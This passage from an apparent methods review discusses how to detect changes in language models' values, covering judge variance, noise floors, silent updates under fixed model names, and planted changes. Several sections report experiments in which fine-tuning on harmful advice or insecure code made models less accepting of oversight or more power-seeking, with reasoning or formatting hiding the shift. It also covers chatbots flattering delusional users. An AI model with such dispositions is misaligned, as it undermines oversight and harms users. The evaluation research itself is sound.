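The MMLU experiment also directly compared ways to use a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times in the same wording left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first added new questions and then new wordings. The extra runs reduced only the run variance, which was small. The gain from new questions could be smaller on a value test, where answers to the same question may vary more between runs.

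### How small a difference judges can detect

Anand studied differences between systems rather than the score of one system, so his results are closer to a comparison of a model before and after an update. He collected about 350,000 ratings on a 0-to-5 scale for answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine judges rated each answer three times. The questions came from three public benchmarks of chatbot quality (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that he selected because systems' scores on it differed widely.

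Because the difficulty of shared questions and the severity of shared judges cancel in a comparison, the error variance that remains in each system's score is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

where *s* stands for systems, *i* for items, *j* for judges and *r* for repeat ratings. The component σ²ₛⱼ is the judges' bias toward particular systems, which more questions cannot reduce.

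The components Anand reports for MT-Bench allow the significance threshold for a difference between two systems, 1.96 × √(2σ²δ), to be calculated for several designs:

| Design | Threshold, in points |
|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 judge, 1 rating each | 0.63 |
| 30 questions, 1 judge, 3 ratings each | 0.61 |
| 80 questions, 1 judge, 1 rating each | 0.54 |
| Unlimited questions, 1 judge | 0.47 |
| 30 questions, 2 judges, 1 rating each | 0.48 |
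| 30 questions, 3 judges, 1 rating each | 0.43 |

A second judge is worth almost as much as an unlimited supply of questions, and a third is worth more. Repeat ratings hardly help.

With the usual number of questions from each of the four question sets, the thresholds ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, and the corresponding minimum detectable changes ranged from 0.59 to 1.77 points. By comparison, the median improvement in 60 results collected from published papers was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold.

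The judge component depends heavily on which models are on the panel. Anand's nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge, reached through a different provider route. He measured reliability as the share of variance in systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. With all nine judges included, a single judge's reliability on MT-Bench was at most 0.60, however many questions it scored. With only the six current models, the limit was 0.80. Changing the provider route produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much variance as the disagreement between different current models.

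The scoring task also affected reliability. When the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. In a smaller test with 12 systems, four judges chose between each system's answer and a fixed baseline model's. They agreed so closely about which systems were better that the limit for one judge rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so researchers using this method need to present each pair of answers in both orders.

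### Repeats that were not repeats

Anand needed repeat ratings because a single run cannot show how noisy the ratings are, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical. The service that relayed his requests to the models had stored the first response and returned it again. If he had not checked the response identifiers, he would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent. The same fault in a study of values would produce a measured noise floor of zero, even at an ordinary sampling temperature.

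He also ran a null test on two further sets of answers from each of 12 systems. The testing procedure used in most papers showed a difference in 2.5% of the pairs from the same system, fewer than the intended 5%. But error bars based only on resampling questions were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for comparisons between different systems.

The two results are compatible because a null test compares samples in the same style, which leaves out the judge-by-system component. Researchers who set a value study's threshold from a null test alone may therefore mistake a judge's stylistic preference for a change in values. Two versions of one model probably differ less in style than Anand's 42 systems do, so his thresholds are likely to be too high for most updates, but nobody has measured by how much.

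### Brands in eight languages

One unusual condition can dominate the whole analysis, as happened in a study by Żatuchin (2026). *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, which models from three providers gave to 15 prompts in eight languages. A sentiment classifier scored each answer, with positive numbers for praise, negative numbers for criticism and zero for neutral text.

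The language of the question accounted for 26.49% of the variance and the brand for only 1.46%. Without the English answers, language's share fell to 5.07% and brand's rose to 2.23%. The classifier had labelled 36% of the English answers negative (591 of 1,620), compared with 0.7% of the answers in the other languages (77 of 11,313).

When Żatuchin removed English, the brand's share of the variance rose because the total variance fell by 65% while the variance due to brand fell by only 47%. The larger share therefore does not mean that brands mattered more. By the same arithmetic, the variance due to language fell by about 93%. Comparisons of variance components before and after an update should use their absolute sizes, because a share can rise while the component shrinks.

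The design also cannot show whether the models were more critical in English. Of the eight languages, only English was in the classifier's documented sentiment training data, which consisted of tweets, so the classifier may have recognized criticism better in English. Because Żatuchin used one classifier throughout, the results cannot separate language's effect on the answers from its effect on the scoring. A multilingual value test with a single judge would have the same problem. Having several judges score the answers in the original and in translation would help distinguish the two explanations.

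### Errors that all judges share

A crossed design measures disagreement, so it misses any error that every judge makes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 models' ratings of primary-school mathematics lessons with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models rated transcripts on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They agreed with each other more than with expert human raters, and the ratings of models closer to the experts did not match pupils' learning any better.

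The researchers then divided the squared gap between ratings and learning among lessons, aspects of teaching, models and prompts. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it. Combining the models made the match with learning worse, both when they had to be unanimous and when models with better test results were given more weight. Judges that agree on what counts as power-seeking could likewise all be wrong in the same way, and a small judge component would then be falsely reassuring.

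### Why the rankings differ

| Study | What the variance describes | Larger sources | Smaller sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety | Average safety score | Judge 43.8%, items 20.8% | Wording and repeat ratings, under 0.5% each |
| Messing, MMLU | Average accuracy | Questions within a subject 72.2% | Wording terms 2.7% |
| Anand, MT-Bench (30 questions, 1 judge, 1 rating) | Error when comparing systems | Judge by system 57%, item by system 18% | Repeat ratings 8% |
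| Żatuchin | Single sentiment scores | Language 26.5% | Brand 1.5% |
| Hardy and Kim | Squared gap between ratings and pupils' learning | Sources other than model and prompt | Model and prompt 15% |

The percentages for Anand are calculated from the components he reports. Each row divides up a different total, which explains much of the disagreement. Noise from repeat ratings almost disappears in an average over thousands of ratings, as in Messing's safety test, but is still visible in an average over 30.

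"Prompt" also means something different in each study. Messing's safety figure comes from rephrasing the judge's instructions while keeping the task and answer format the same. In Anand's study, the prompt was part of the system under test, and the three configurations of each model accounted for 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench but none on the questions he selected. Żatuchin changed the language of the question. A small effect of wording in one design is therefore not evidence that the wording of a value question has little effect on the answers.

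The ranking also depends on whether the result has to hold for new judges. If the conclusion concerns only Messing's three judges, the 43.8% no longer counts as error, and the standard error of the full design falls by about a quarter. If a study over time keeps the same judges, wordings and items, the only remaining error comes from their interactions with the change in the model and from randomness in the model's answers.

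These experiments measure that last source poorly. Messing's safety test and Anand's main experiment repeated the ratings on stored answers, so they can't separate variation in a model's answers from differences between items. For a pilot study, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings, two judges and three ratings, or 540 calls to the judges. A pilot for a value study would also need fresh answers. Two answers per item from each of two versions of the model would raise the total to 2,160 ratings and show how much the judges' preferences shift between versions.

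## Observations of deployed models over time

Commercial models can behave differently from one month to the next, sometimes even when the provider describes the version as fixed. But most studies that report such changes did not measure how much an unchanged model's scores vary, so they are better evidence for large shifts than for small ones. One of the most dramatic reported changes probably came from a fault in data collection.

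### What a model's name guarantees

Providers offer models under two kinds of name. The name of a fixed version, or snapshot, should refer to the same parameters for as long as that version is available. A repointable name refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses, so a study that uses one may test two different models without changing its code.

| What the researcher queries | Example | What can change |
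|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Serving software, safety filters, sampling |
| Repointable name | gpt-5-chat-latest | All of these, and the model itself |
| Chat product | ChatGPT's website | All of these, plus hidden instructions and the choice of model for each message |

A model name without a date can still refer to a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which states that the company does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". This policy covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose name has no date. The documentation also says that the software around the model can change, including the systems that route requests, screen them for safety and sample tokens, and it describes the effects as "minor differences".

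Outside observers cannot inspect a commercial model's parameters. They see its replies, the number of tokens it processed, and any identifiers the provider returns, though these identifiers proved a poor guide in the experiments with judges. Token counts are occasionally informative. When Huang set a reasoning budget for three Claude models, the provider counted every matched prompt as 29 tokens longer than without the budget, so the serving system was evidently adding something, though the count doesn't show what.

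Faults in the serving system, such as those Anthropic described in September 2025, can also change a model's answers while its parameters stay the same. Suppose a fault affects 10% of requests and lowers the rate at which the model declines extra power from 80% to 50% on those requests. The overall rate then falls by 3 points, to 77%. A null test run during the fault would find no difference, because both samples would contain the same share of faulty replies. Spreading each wave over several days and repeating some prompts each day makes a temporary fault easier to notice.

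### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early comparison of model versions across dates (released in 2023, published in 2024). Kaplan reports that they found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, finding rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan calls this the closest published counterpart of his null test.

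These rates can be converted into a rough noise floor. If a model disagrees with itself on yes-or-no questions at a rate *d*, the variance of a single answer is *d*/2, as with a judge's labels, and the standard error of the difference between two scores on the same *n* questions is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With a rate of 7.0%, the significance threshold is 2.3 points for a test of 500 questions and 8.2 points for one of 40. Large changes on long tests would be far above the threshold. But a low noise floor does not show what caused a change. For example, an update that changes only the format of a model's answers can lower its score if the scoring software no longer recognizes them.

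### Yes-no bias in moral judgment

Huang ran the most detailed of these studies in the summer of 2026. He or she gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the models reasoned. In each dilemma, one action serves the greater good by harming someone or breaking a moral rule, and the other follows the rule. The models answered about 1.35 million prompts at temperature 1, each in a fresh conversation.

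The study's main question was whether a "yes" means approval. A model that approves of an action should say "yes" when asked if it approves and "no" when asked if it opposes. Suppose it says "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and "no" to the second 80% of the time. Its measured support for the action is then 30% on the first question and 80% on the second. The average, 55%, is the better estimate, and the 50-point gap shows a tendency to answer "no".

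That pull could come from the word itself or from its place in the list of options. To separate the two, Huang asked each question with "yes" first and with "no" first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the gap was 91 points with "yes" first, which implies a gap of about 48 points with "no" first. The average of the two, 70 points, is the effect of the word, and the remaining 21 points are the effect of position.

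Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed this check because its gap was only 8 points. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and varied the label and position of the affirmative answer. Every question appeared in both an "approve" and an "oppose" version, so a model with consistent views should affirm half the time. Luna affirmed about 71% of the time. It tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, and rearranging the labels would not have removed this tendency.

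Free-text answers avoided the labels. Two judge models classified the decisions and agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. For each configuration, Huang compared the decisions with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was. The median correlation was 0.87, much stronger than the agreement between free text and questionnaires in Chetvergov and colleagues' study, but both of Huang's methods used the same 18 to 20 dilemmas.

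### Identical prompts sent weeks apart

Huang later repeated the test on three of the configurations, this time reversing each question by rewording all of it instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Many prompts were byte-identical in the two versions, so they served as a retest.

| Model, without reasoning | Time between tests | Pairs compared | Same answer | Change in average stance, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
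|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 |

These are some of the few figures on how consistently a commercial model answers the same moral questions. For a test of 40 yes-or-no items, each asked once per wave, they imply a minimum detectable change of about 7 points for Haiku, 5 for Sonnet and 17 for Luna, assuming an update affects all items equally.

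Luna's lower agreement is probably sampling noise rather than drift. Its answers matched in 82.5% of the pairs collected about three days apart and in 85.7% of those collected about two weeks apart. If the model had been drifting, agreement should have fallen with time. This test is weak because the shorter interval had only 126 pairs, but the stable average is also evidence against drift.

The high agreement of the two Claude models is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because both strongly favoured "no", which by itself makes answers repeat. The noise floor might be higher on a test where they gave both answers often. The agreement rates also cover only the 74% to 81% of repeated prompts for which both answers were readable.

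### Using stable cases as a scale

Huang uses the retests to measure how much results differ when the prompts are identical, and treats a difference between the two versions of the test as notable if it is much larger than that. For example, Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.13 when the questions were reworded, on a scale where 0 means no tendency and 1 means always affirming. The passage of time is unlikely to have caused this drop, because Luna's average stance barely moved when identical prompts were retested, so the tendency depended heavily on the wording.

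For each model, Huang divides the smallest difference detected between the versions by the change in average stance when identical prompts are retested. The ratios are 18 for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 149 for Luna. They exaggerate the precision of the test because a retest change can be close to zero by luck, as Luna's 0.0007 probably was. It is safer to divide by the far end of the 95% interval for the retest change, which is 0.019 for Haiku, 0.008 for Sonnet and 0.026 for Luna. The ratios then drop to about 7, 6 and 4.

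Even these figures may be too high, because the retest changes are averages over thousands of answers, while some of the differences come from only a few hundred. The noise floor for a change should be calculated using the same statistic and the same number of answers as the change itself.

One of Huang's results shows why such a control is useful. Another measure of Luna's yes-no bias rose significantly between the two versions, by 0.19 (from 0.14 to 0.33). But the same measure rose by 0.17 on a dilemma whose prompts were identical in both versions. Huang therefore did not treat the 0.19 rise as a clean effect of the new wording, although a single dilemma is too little to estimate the noise properly.

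### A change under a fixed name

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did change, although its name is one of those that Anthropic describes as fixed. Huang compared matched prompts from June and August 2026, about seven weeks apart, and found a mixed picture:

- With a low level of reasoning requested, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August.
- With reasoning off, a measure of its bias towards one position in the list shrank from −0.176 to −0.091.
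- Its yes-no gap with reasoning off was −0.273 on both dates.
- It began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

The disappearance of reasoning is far too large to be retest noise. The position result is less certain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts. For another difference between two collections, also based on 11 matched groups, Huang gives a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.153. That implies a standard error of about 0.046, which would put the change of 0.085 just below the significance threshold. The bias declined by 41% to 48% in two larger comparisons, so it probably shrank, but by an uncertain amount.

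The yes-no gap matched to three decimal places partly by luck, since two random samples rarely agree so closely even when nothing has changed. Still, a study that tracked only this gap would have missed the other changes.

Huang does not identify the cause. If Anthropic's documentation is accurate, the parameters stayed the same and something in the serving system changed, such as the rule that decides when the model reasons. The prompts also differed slightly, because Huang sent them through a command-line program that adds text visible to the model, including the date and the program's version. The fixed parts of this text did not change, and a new date seems unlikely to stop a model from reasoning.

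In a study over time, a model's value score could shift even if its parameters stay the same, because the model may go from reasoning frequently to not reasoning at all. Researchers should record how much the model actually reasoned, as well as the reasoning setting they requested.

Huang recommends that anyone who adds data from a later date first repeat some of the earlier prompts and report how much the answers changed. Huang also recommends mixing question formats across dates. Huang's main study collected data for one format after another, so within a configuration one can hardly tell a change over time from a difference between formats.

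### An effect that was exactly zero in June

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied GPT-4o's preferences as a judge. A DeepSeek model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline answer, and the software made winning strategies more likely to be chosen again and losing ones less likely.

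Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The software trained a mix of strategies on task type *B* alone, giving the weights $w_B$, and another on type *A* followed by type *B*, giving $w_{A \to B}$. The carry-over is the distance between the two mixes, relative to the size of the first:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

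In May 2026, the carry-over from text tasks to visual tasks averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight repetitions. Both batches used the fixed version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Liu accessed through api2d, a relay service. Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

Random variation can't explain the drop. The May repetitions had a standard deviation of 0.38, so a difference of about 0.37 between the averages of two batches of eight would be significant. However, a failed measurement can also produce a result far outside the noise floor.

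The exact zeros suggest a failure. The software chose strategies at random, so two rounds of training should produce slightly different mixes whatever the judge prefers. Over 30 rounds, each win raised a strategy's weight by about 8% and each loss lowered it by about 4%. A rough calculation gives a carry-over of 0.1 to 0.2 even for a judge that chose at random or always chose the same side. A result of exactly zero almost certainly means the weights never changed, as would happen if the software received no usable verdicts.

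Results for other judges fit this explanation. With one Qwen model, 25 of the 30 repetitions gave exactly zero but the average was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1, close to the full effect seen in May. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, 29 of 30 repetitions gave zero and the other gave about 1.0. This pattern looks more like a process that either worked or failed than a preference that had weakened. In a separate part of the study, a GPT-4o run ended with all strategies equally weighted and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artifact.

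The strongest evidence against a lasting update is that the effect came back. On 27 June, Liu tested the same fixed version through a different access service, DMXAPI. The carry-over from text to visual tasks averaged 1.25 over five repetitions, and none gave zero. If OpenAI had permanently changed the model behind this name, the effect should have been missing there too. (Liu describes a test through DMXAPI as a completed replication on the official interface, but the paper's limitations section says no official replication was attempted.)

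OpenAI may have made a temporary change, or api2d may have sent the requests to another model. Either could have caused the zeros if the new replies were in a format the software could not read. A change in the judge's preferences alone would not have produced them. The stored replies from June, if they exist, could show what happened. Researchers can guard against such errors more simply by counting the usable verdicts in every run and including a few comparisons with an obvious winner. If the judge fails those, they should check the measurement setup before drawing conclusions about the model.

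### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders scored each reply for four positive behaviors, such as pushing back, and four negative ones, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true.

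The researchers compared their own tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. Both waves used the same 14 opening prompts, and GPT-5 graded both. In August, the model served as gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

The comparison over time did not include a repeat run on the same date, which would have shown how much results from 14 conversations vary by chance. Other data in the paper suggest that they vary a good deal. When ChatGPT-5 ran in its normal chat interface, its score for escalating the emotional tone averaged 0.28 per reply, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. If two waves of 14 such conversations were compared without matching them by prompt, their averages would have to differ by about 0.33 to be significant. Even if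 the behavior had disappeared completely, the drop of 0.28 would not have been significant. Matching the prompts would lower the threshold, but the researchers would need repeated conversations to know by how much.

A reversal across all the behaviors together is probably too large to be chance. GPT-4o, a partial control, scored about the same in both waves. A change in the simulated user or the grader should have affected its scores too, so such a change is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

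The control does not account for a serving fault that affected only one model, or for differences in how the two groups accessed the models. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that relays requests, while they describe SpiralBench as using each provider's own interface. They also found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the programming interface, although OpenAI offers the programming-interface version for evaluating the chat model.

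The results are good evidence that the system behind gpt-5-chat-latest behaved very differently on the two dates, but they don't show that a fixed model drifted. Kirgis and colleagues write that the model and version had stayed the same. However, only the name is known to be unchanged, and OpenAI can point it to a different model. The simplest explanation is that a new model was behind the name on the second date.

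### Moral values across editions

According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) compared the moral values of successive released editions of 14 models. Researchers know that the model changed between editions, so they don't need a silent update to explain a difference, but they still need a noise floor. Kaplan notes that none of the studies of deployed models he reviews, including this one and those by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues, reports the smallest change it could detect.

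The number of chance differences mistaken for real changes grows with the number of comparisons. If a study compared two versions of each of 14 models on ten values, it would make 140 comparisons, and about seven would pass the 5% significance threshold even if no values had changed. Without an estimate of the noise floor, a researcher could not apply that threshold and might describe many more chance differences as changes in values. A large shift that appears in several models and persists when the researcher repeats the test would be more convincing than a long list of small shifts.

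## Tests against changes planted on purpose

A low noise floor doesn't show that a test can detect a change in values. Suppose a test makes the right answer so obvious that every version of a model declines extra power on every item. Repeated scores never differ, so the noise floor and the calculated minimum detectable change are both zero. But an update could make the model much keener on power without changing its score. Researchers can check whether a test responds to change by changing a model on purpose and measuring it again. This is a positive control, and the null test is a negative control.

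Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested a measure of answer quality with two positive controls, which were versions of a model that skipped many of its layers to save time. A judge rated answers from these versions and the normal model from 1 to 7. Earlier measurements had put the losses at 0.59 and 1.05 points, and the new test found losses of 1.07 and 1.67. It ranked the two versions correctly, but the losses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as predicted, which Kaplan attributes to random sampling and harder questions. A planted change is therefore better evidence that a test responds in the right direction than that its scale is accurate.

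### Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice

In October 2026, Kaplan planted changes in two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. He measured them with three sets of questions:

- Self-interest: 30 questions, each in six wordings, about declining resources or access that a task doesn't need.
- Oversight: 30 questions, each in six wordings, about accepting being stopped or modified.
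- Harmful requests: 35 single requests that the model should refuse.

He then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100% and keeping the rest correct. The training did not cover power or oversight. Kaplan relied on a side effect that earlier researchers had found, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

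He compared each model with a version trained only on the correct answers, because fine-tuning itself has effects. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal of harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Had he used the original models as the baseline, he would have attributed those drops to the harmful advice. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests methods for detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, uses a similar control. It trains a model on 100 of the questions and compares the results on those with the results on another 100 left out of training.

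Kaplan's experiment can show whether a score changes when a model receives harmful advice, and whether it changes more when the model receives more of it. It can't show whether the score changes by the right amount, because Kaplan doesn't know how much the advice should have changed each model's values. A laboratory can check a scale with a 100-gram weight, but nobody has a model whose self-interest is known to have risen by 10 points.

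An overall score can miss changes in individual dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, fully harmful advice lowered Qwen's self-interest score by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which implies a minimum detectable change of about 7.6 points. If the other five scores had stayed the same and all seven had counted equally, the overall score would have fallen by 4.9 points, too little for that run to detect reliably.

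Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had changed most, and wrote new questions about both. Effects that researchers select for their size usually shrink when measured again. Self-interest fell 12 points in the main study.

### The null test and the smallest detectable change

Every version of each model answered every question twice at temperature 0.7. Across 40 null tests on self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points, but positive and negative differences nearly cancelled, so the average difference was 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. For oversight it excluded zero in one case, and for harmful requests in none.

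Kaplan pooled both samples when he compared two versions. If the typical difference of 3 points is a standard deviation, pooling reduces the standard error to 3/√2, or 2.1 points, and the minimum detectable change is about 5.9 points. The table lists the figures he reports for particular comparisons, in percentage points, which vary around this value.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
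|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning on has the lowest figures for self-interest because it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for variation. Llama did so about 63% of the time. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is nearly five times as large at 63% as at 95%, which alone would make the minimum detectable change 2.2 times as large. The rest of the gap is probably because Llama's answers to different wordings of a question were more closely correlated. Kaplan would need 50 to 140 questions, instead of 30, to detect a 5-point change on the noisier models.

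His intervals leave out variation between server instances, meaning separately rented machines with the same software. The unmodified Qwen's scores differed by up to about 3 points between instances. He measured the reasoning-on versions on different instances, so a difference between machines could be mistaken for a change close to the detection limit. It is not certain that the machines really differed. One gap of 2.8 points had a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.6, and it shrank to 0.3 points when he set aside replies that took no position. Still, the two waves of a study over time will often run on different machines, so the researcher also needs to repeat the null test across machines.

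### A change that reasoning hid

The table shows how the harmful share of the training data affected the scores, in percentage points relative to the version trained on correct advice. The last two rows give the share of harmful answers to medical questions not in the training data.

| | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
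| Self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest score, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the score moved by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 with reasoning off. The model's parameters were the same in both tests. The test with reasoning on missed the effect of the training, even though it was the more precise of the two and could detect a change of about 3 points.

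The result with reasoning on was still a fair measurement of the answers people would get in that mode. But it did not show that the training had left the model unchanged, since an operator who turned off reasoning to save money would get very different answers.

Measurements of the model's internal activity support the larger figure. When 75% of the training data was harmful, an internal measure associated with power-seeking and the self-interest score with reasoning off had both moved 71% as far as they did at 100%. However, training on correct advice had already moved the internal measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. A shift in the internal measure alone can therefore show a change in the model without showing that its values changed.

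Kaplan offers three possible explanations for the effect of reasoning, and more than one may be right:

- The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly.
- Reasoning may let the model's original safety training override what it learned from the harmful advice.
- Reasoning raises every version's score, and near the top of the scale there is less room for differences to show.

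A short period of reasoning hid most of the change. With at most 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the end, the drop at 75% harmful shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7. In another experiment, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. The drop was about 15 points with this filler, 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. If dots do hide part of the change, that supports the first explanation, because dots contain no deliberation. But the difference between filler and no reasoning was significant in only one of four comparisons. The larger effect of real reasoning fits the second explanation.

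By a rough calculation, the ceiling can explain only part of the gap. With reasoning off, the version trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer 87.8% of the time, and the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave it 57.4% of the time. The odds of an aligned answer therefore fell from 7.2 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, a factor of 5.3. With reasoning on, the correct-advice version gave the aligned answer 96.6% of the time. Cutting its odds by the same factor would give 84.2%, so the ceiling could shrink the 30-point change to about 12 points, but the measured change was only 1.2 points. At 100% harmful advice, the same calculation predicts a drop of 20 points, and Kaplan measured 12.

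When Qwen ran out of tokens while reasoning, he discarded the attempt and asked again, which may also have hidden some of the change. In the experiment that instead cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% version scored a detectable 4.4 points lower than the correct-advice version. The change may be larger in the longest chains of reasoning, although his evidence for this is exploratory.

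*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that four Qwen3 models generally did worse on three safety tests with reasoning on. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 23.1% of the time with reasoning and 7.6% without it.

Kaplan's study is also small and has only one author. Both models have only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and most doses were tested with a single training run. He did not test any provider's updates, which may change a model differently from fine-tuning on bad advice. The difference between 1.2 and 30.4 points is far too large to be noise, but it is unknown how often reasoning hides changes in larger models.

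### Planted changes in other formats

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found another planted change that ordinary questions did not detect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they told the same model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. Repeating the ordinary questions more often would have measured the near-zero rate more precisely without revealing the problem.

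Conversely, a questionnaire can detect a change that doesn't extend to other tasks. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to give low ratings to statements about one of the ten Schwartz values and keep their usual ratings for the other nine. They trained a control model the same way but left all its ratings unchanged. They then compared the models' judgments of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, using a score that is positive when judgments shift in the direction expected from a weaker commitment to the value.

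For security, the score was positive in all three models, from 10.6 to 60.7. For conformity, the questionnaire ratings fell as intended, but the score for moral judgments was between −2.4 and −3.6. The researchers tested only for positive shifts, so p-values of 0.99 or more imply that these small shifts in the wrong direction were probably not due to chance either.

The positive scores should be read with some caution, because moving probability to the neutral verdict usually earns half credit. A model that had been split evenly between blaming and excusing the narrator would get a positive score just for becoming more neutral.

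Some methods can detect much smaller changes but can't identify what kind of change occurred. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities of the first token in a model's replies at different times. In tests on models with small planted changes, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. A researcher could use it to decide when to repeat a value test, but the first token's probabilities can shift for reasons unrelated to values.

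### Neutral and strong additions to the prompt

Researchers can also plant a change in the prompt, which works for commercial models they cannot train. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether personal information about a user changes the values in a model's reasoning. They chose 422 questions that have no single correct answer but whose answers should not depend on who is asking.

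A judge assigned each step of the model's reasoning to a value category. The researchers then measured the distance between two sequences of categories by aligning them as closely as possible, counting the mismatches and dividing by the length of the longer sequence. If the reasoning goes from "protective" to "social" to "practical" without the personal information, and from "personal" to "social" to "practical" with it, one of the three steps differs, so the distance is 0.33. Repeating a step does not increase the distance.

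As a negative control, the researchers added a meaningless prefix to the question, such as "Okay" or a blank space. As a positive control, they added a short account of a major life event, such as a bereavement or a serious illness. The table shows how much each addition raised the distance above the noise floor, which they measured with nothing added.

| Text before the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-4B |
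|---|---|---|
| Meaningless prefix | +11.3% | +2.0% |
| Major life event | +77.8% | +23.2% |

Only the increases for life events were significant. Short personal facts, such as the user's age or occupation, raised the distance for Claude by 30% to 50%, so the measure showed a clear gradation.

The life events took several sentences, while the meaningless prefixes were at most a word or a few characters, so some of the life events' larger effect could come from adding a paragraph of any kind. Testing an equally long account of something irrelevant, such as the weather, would separate the effect of length from that of content.

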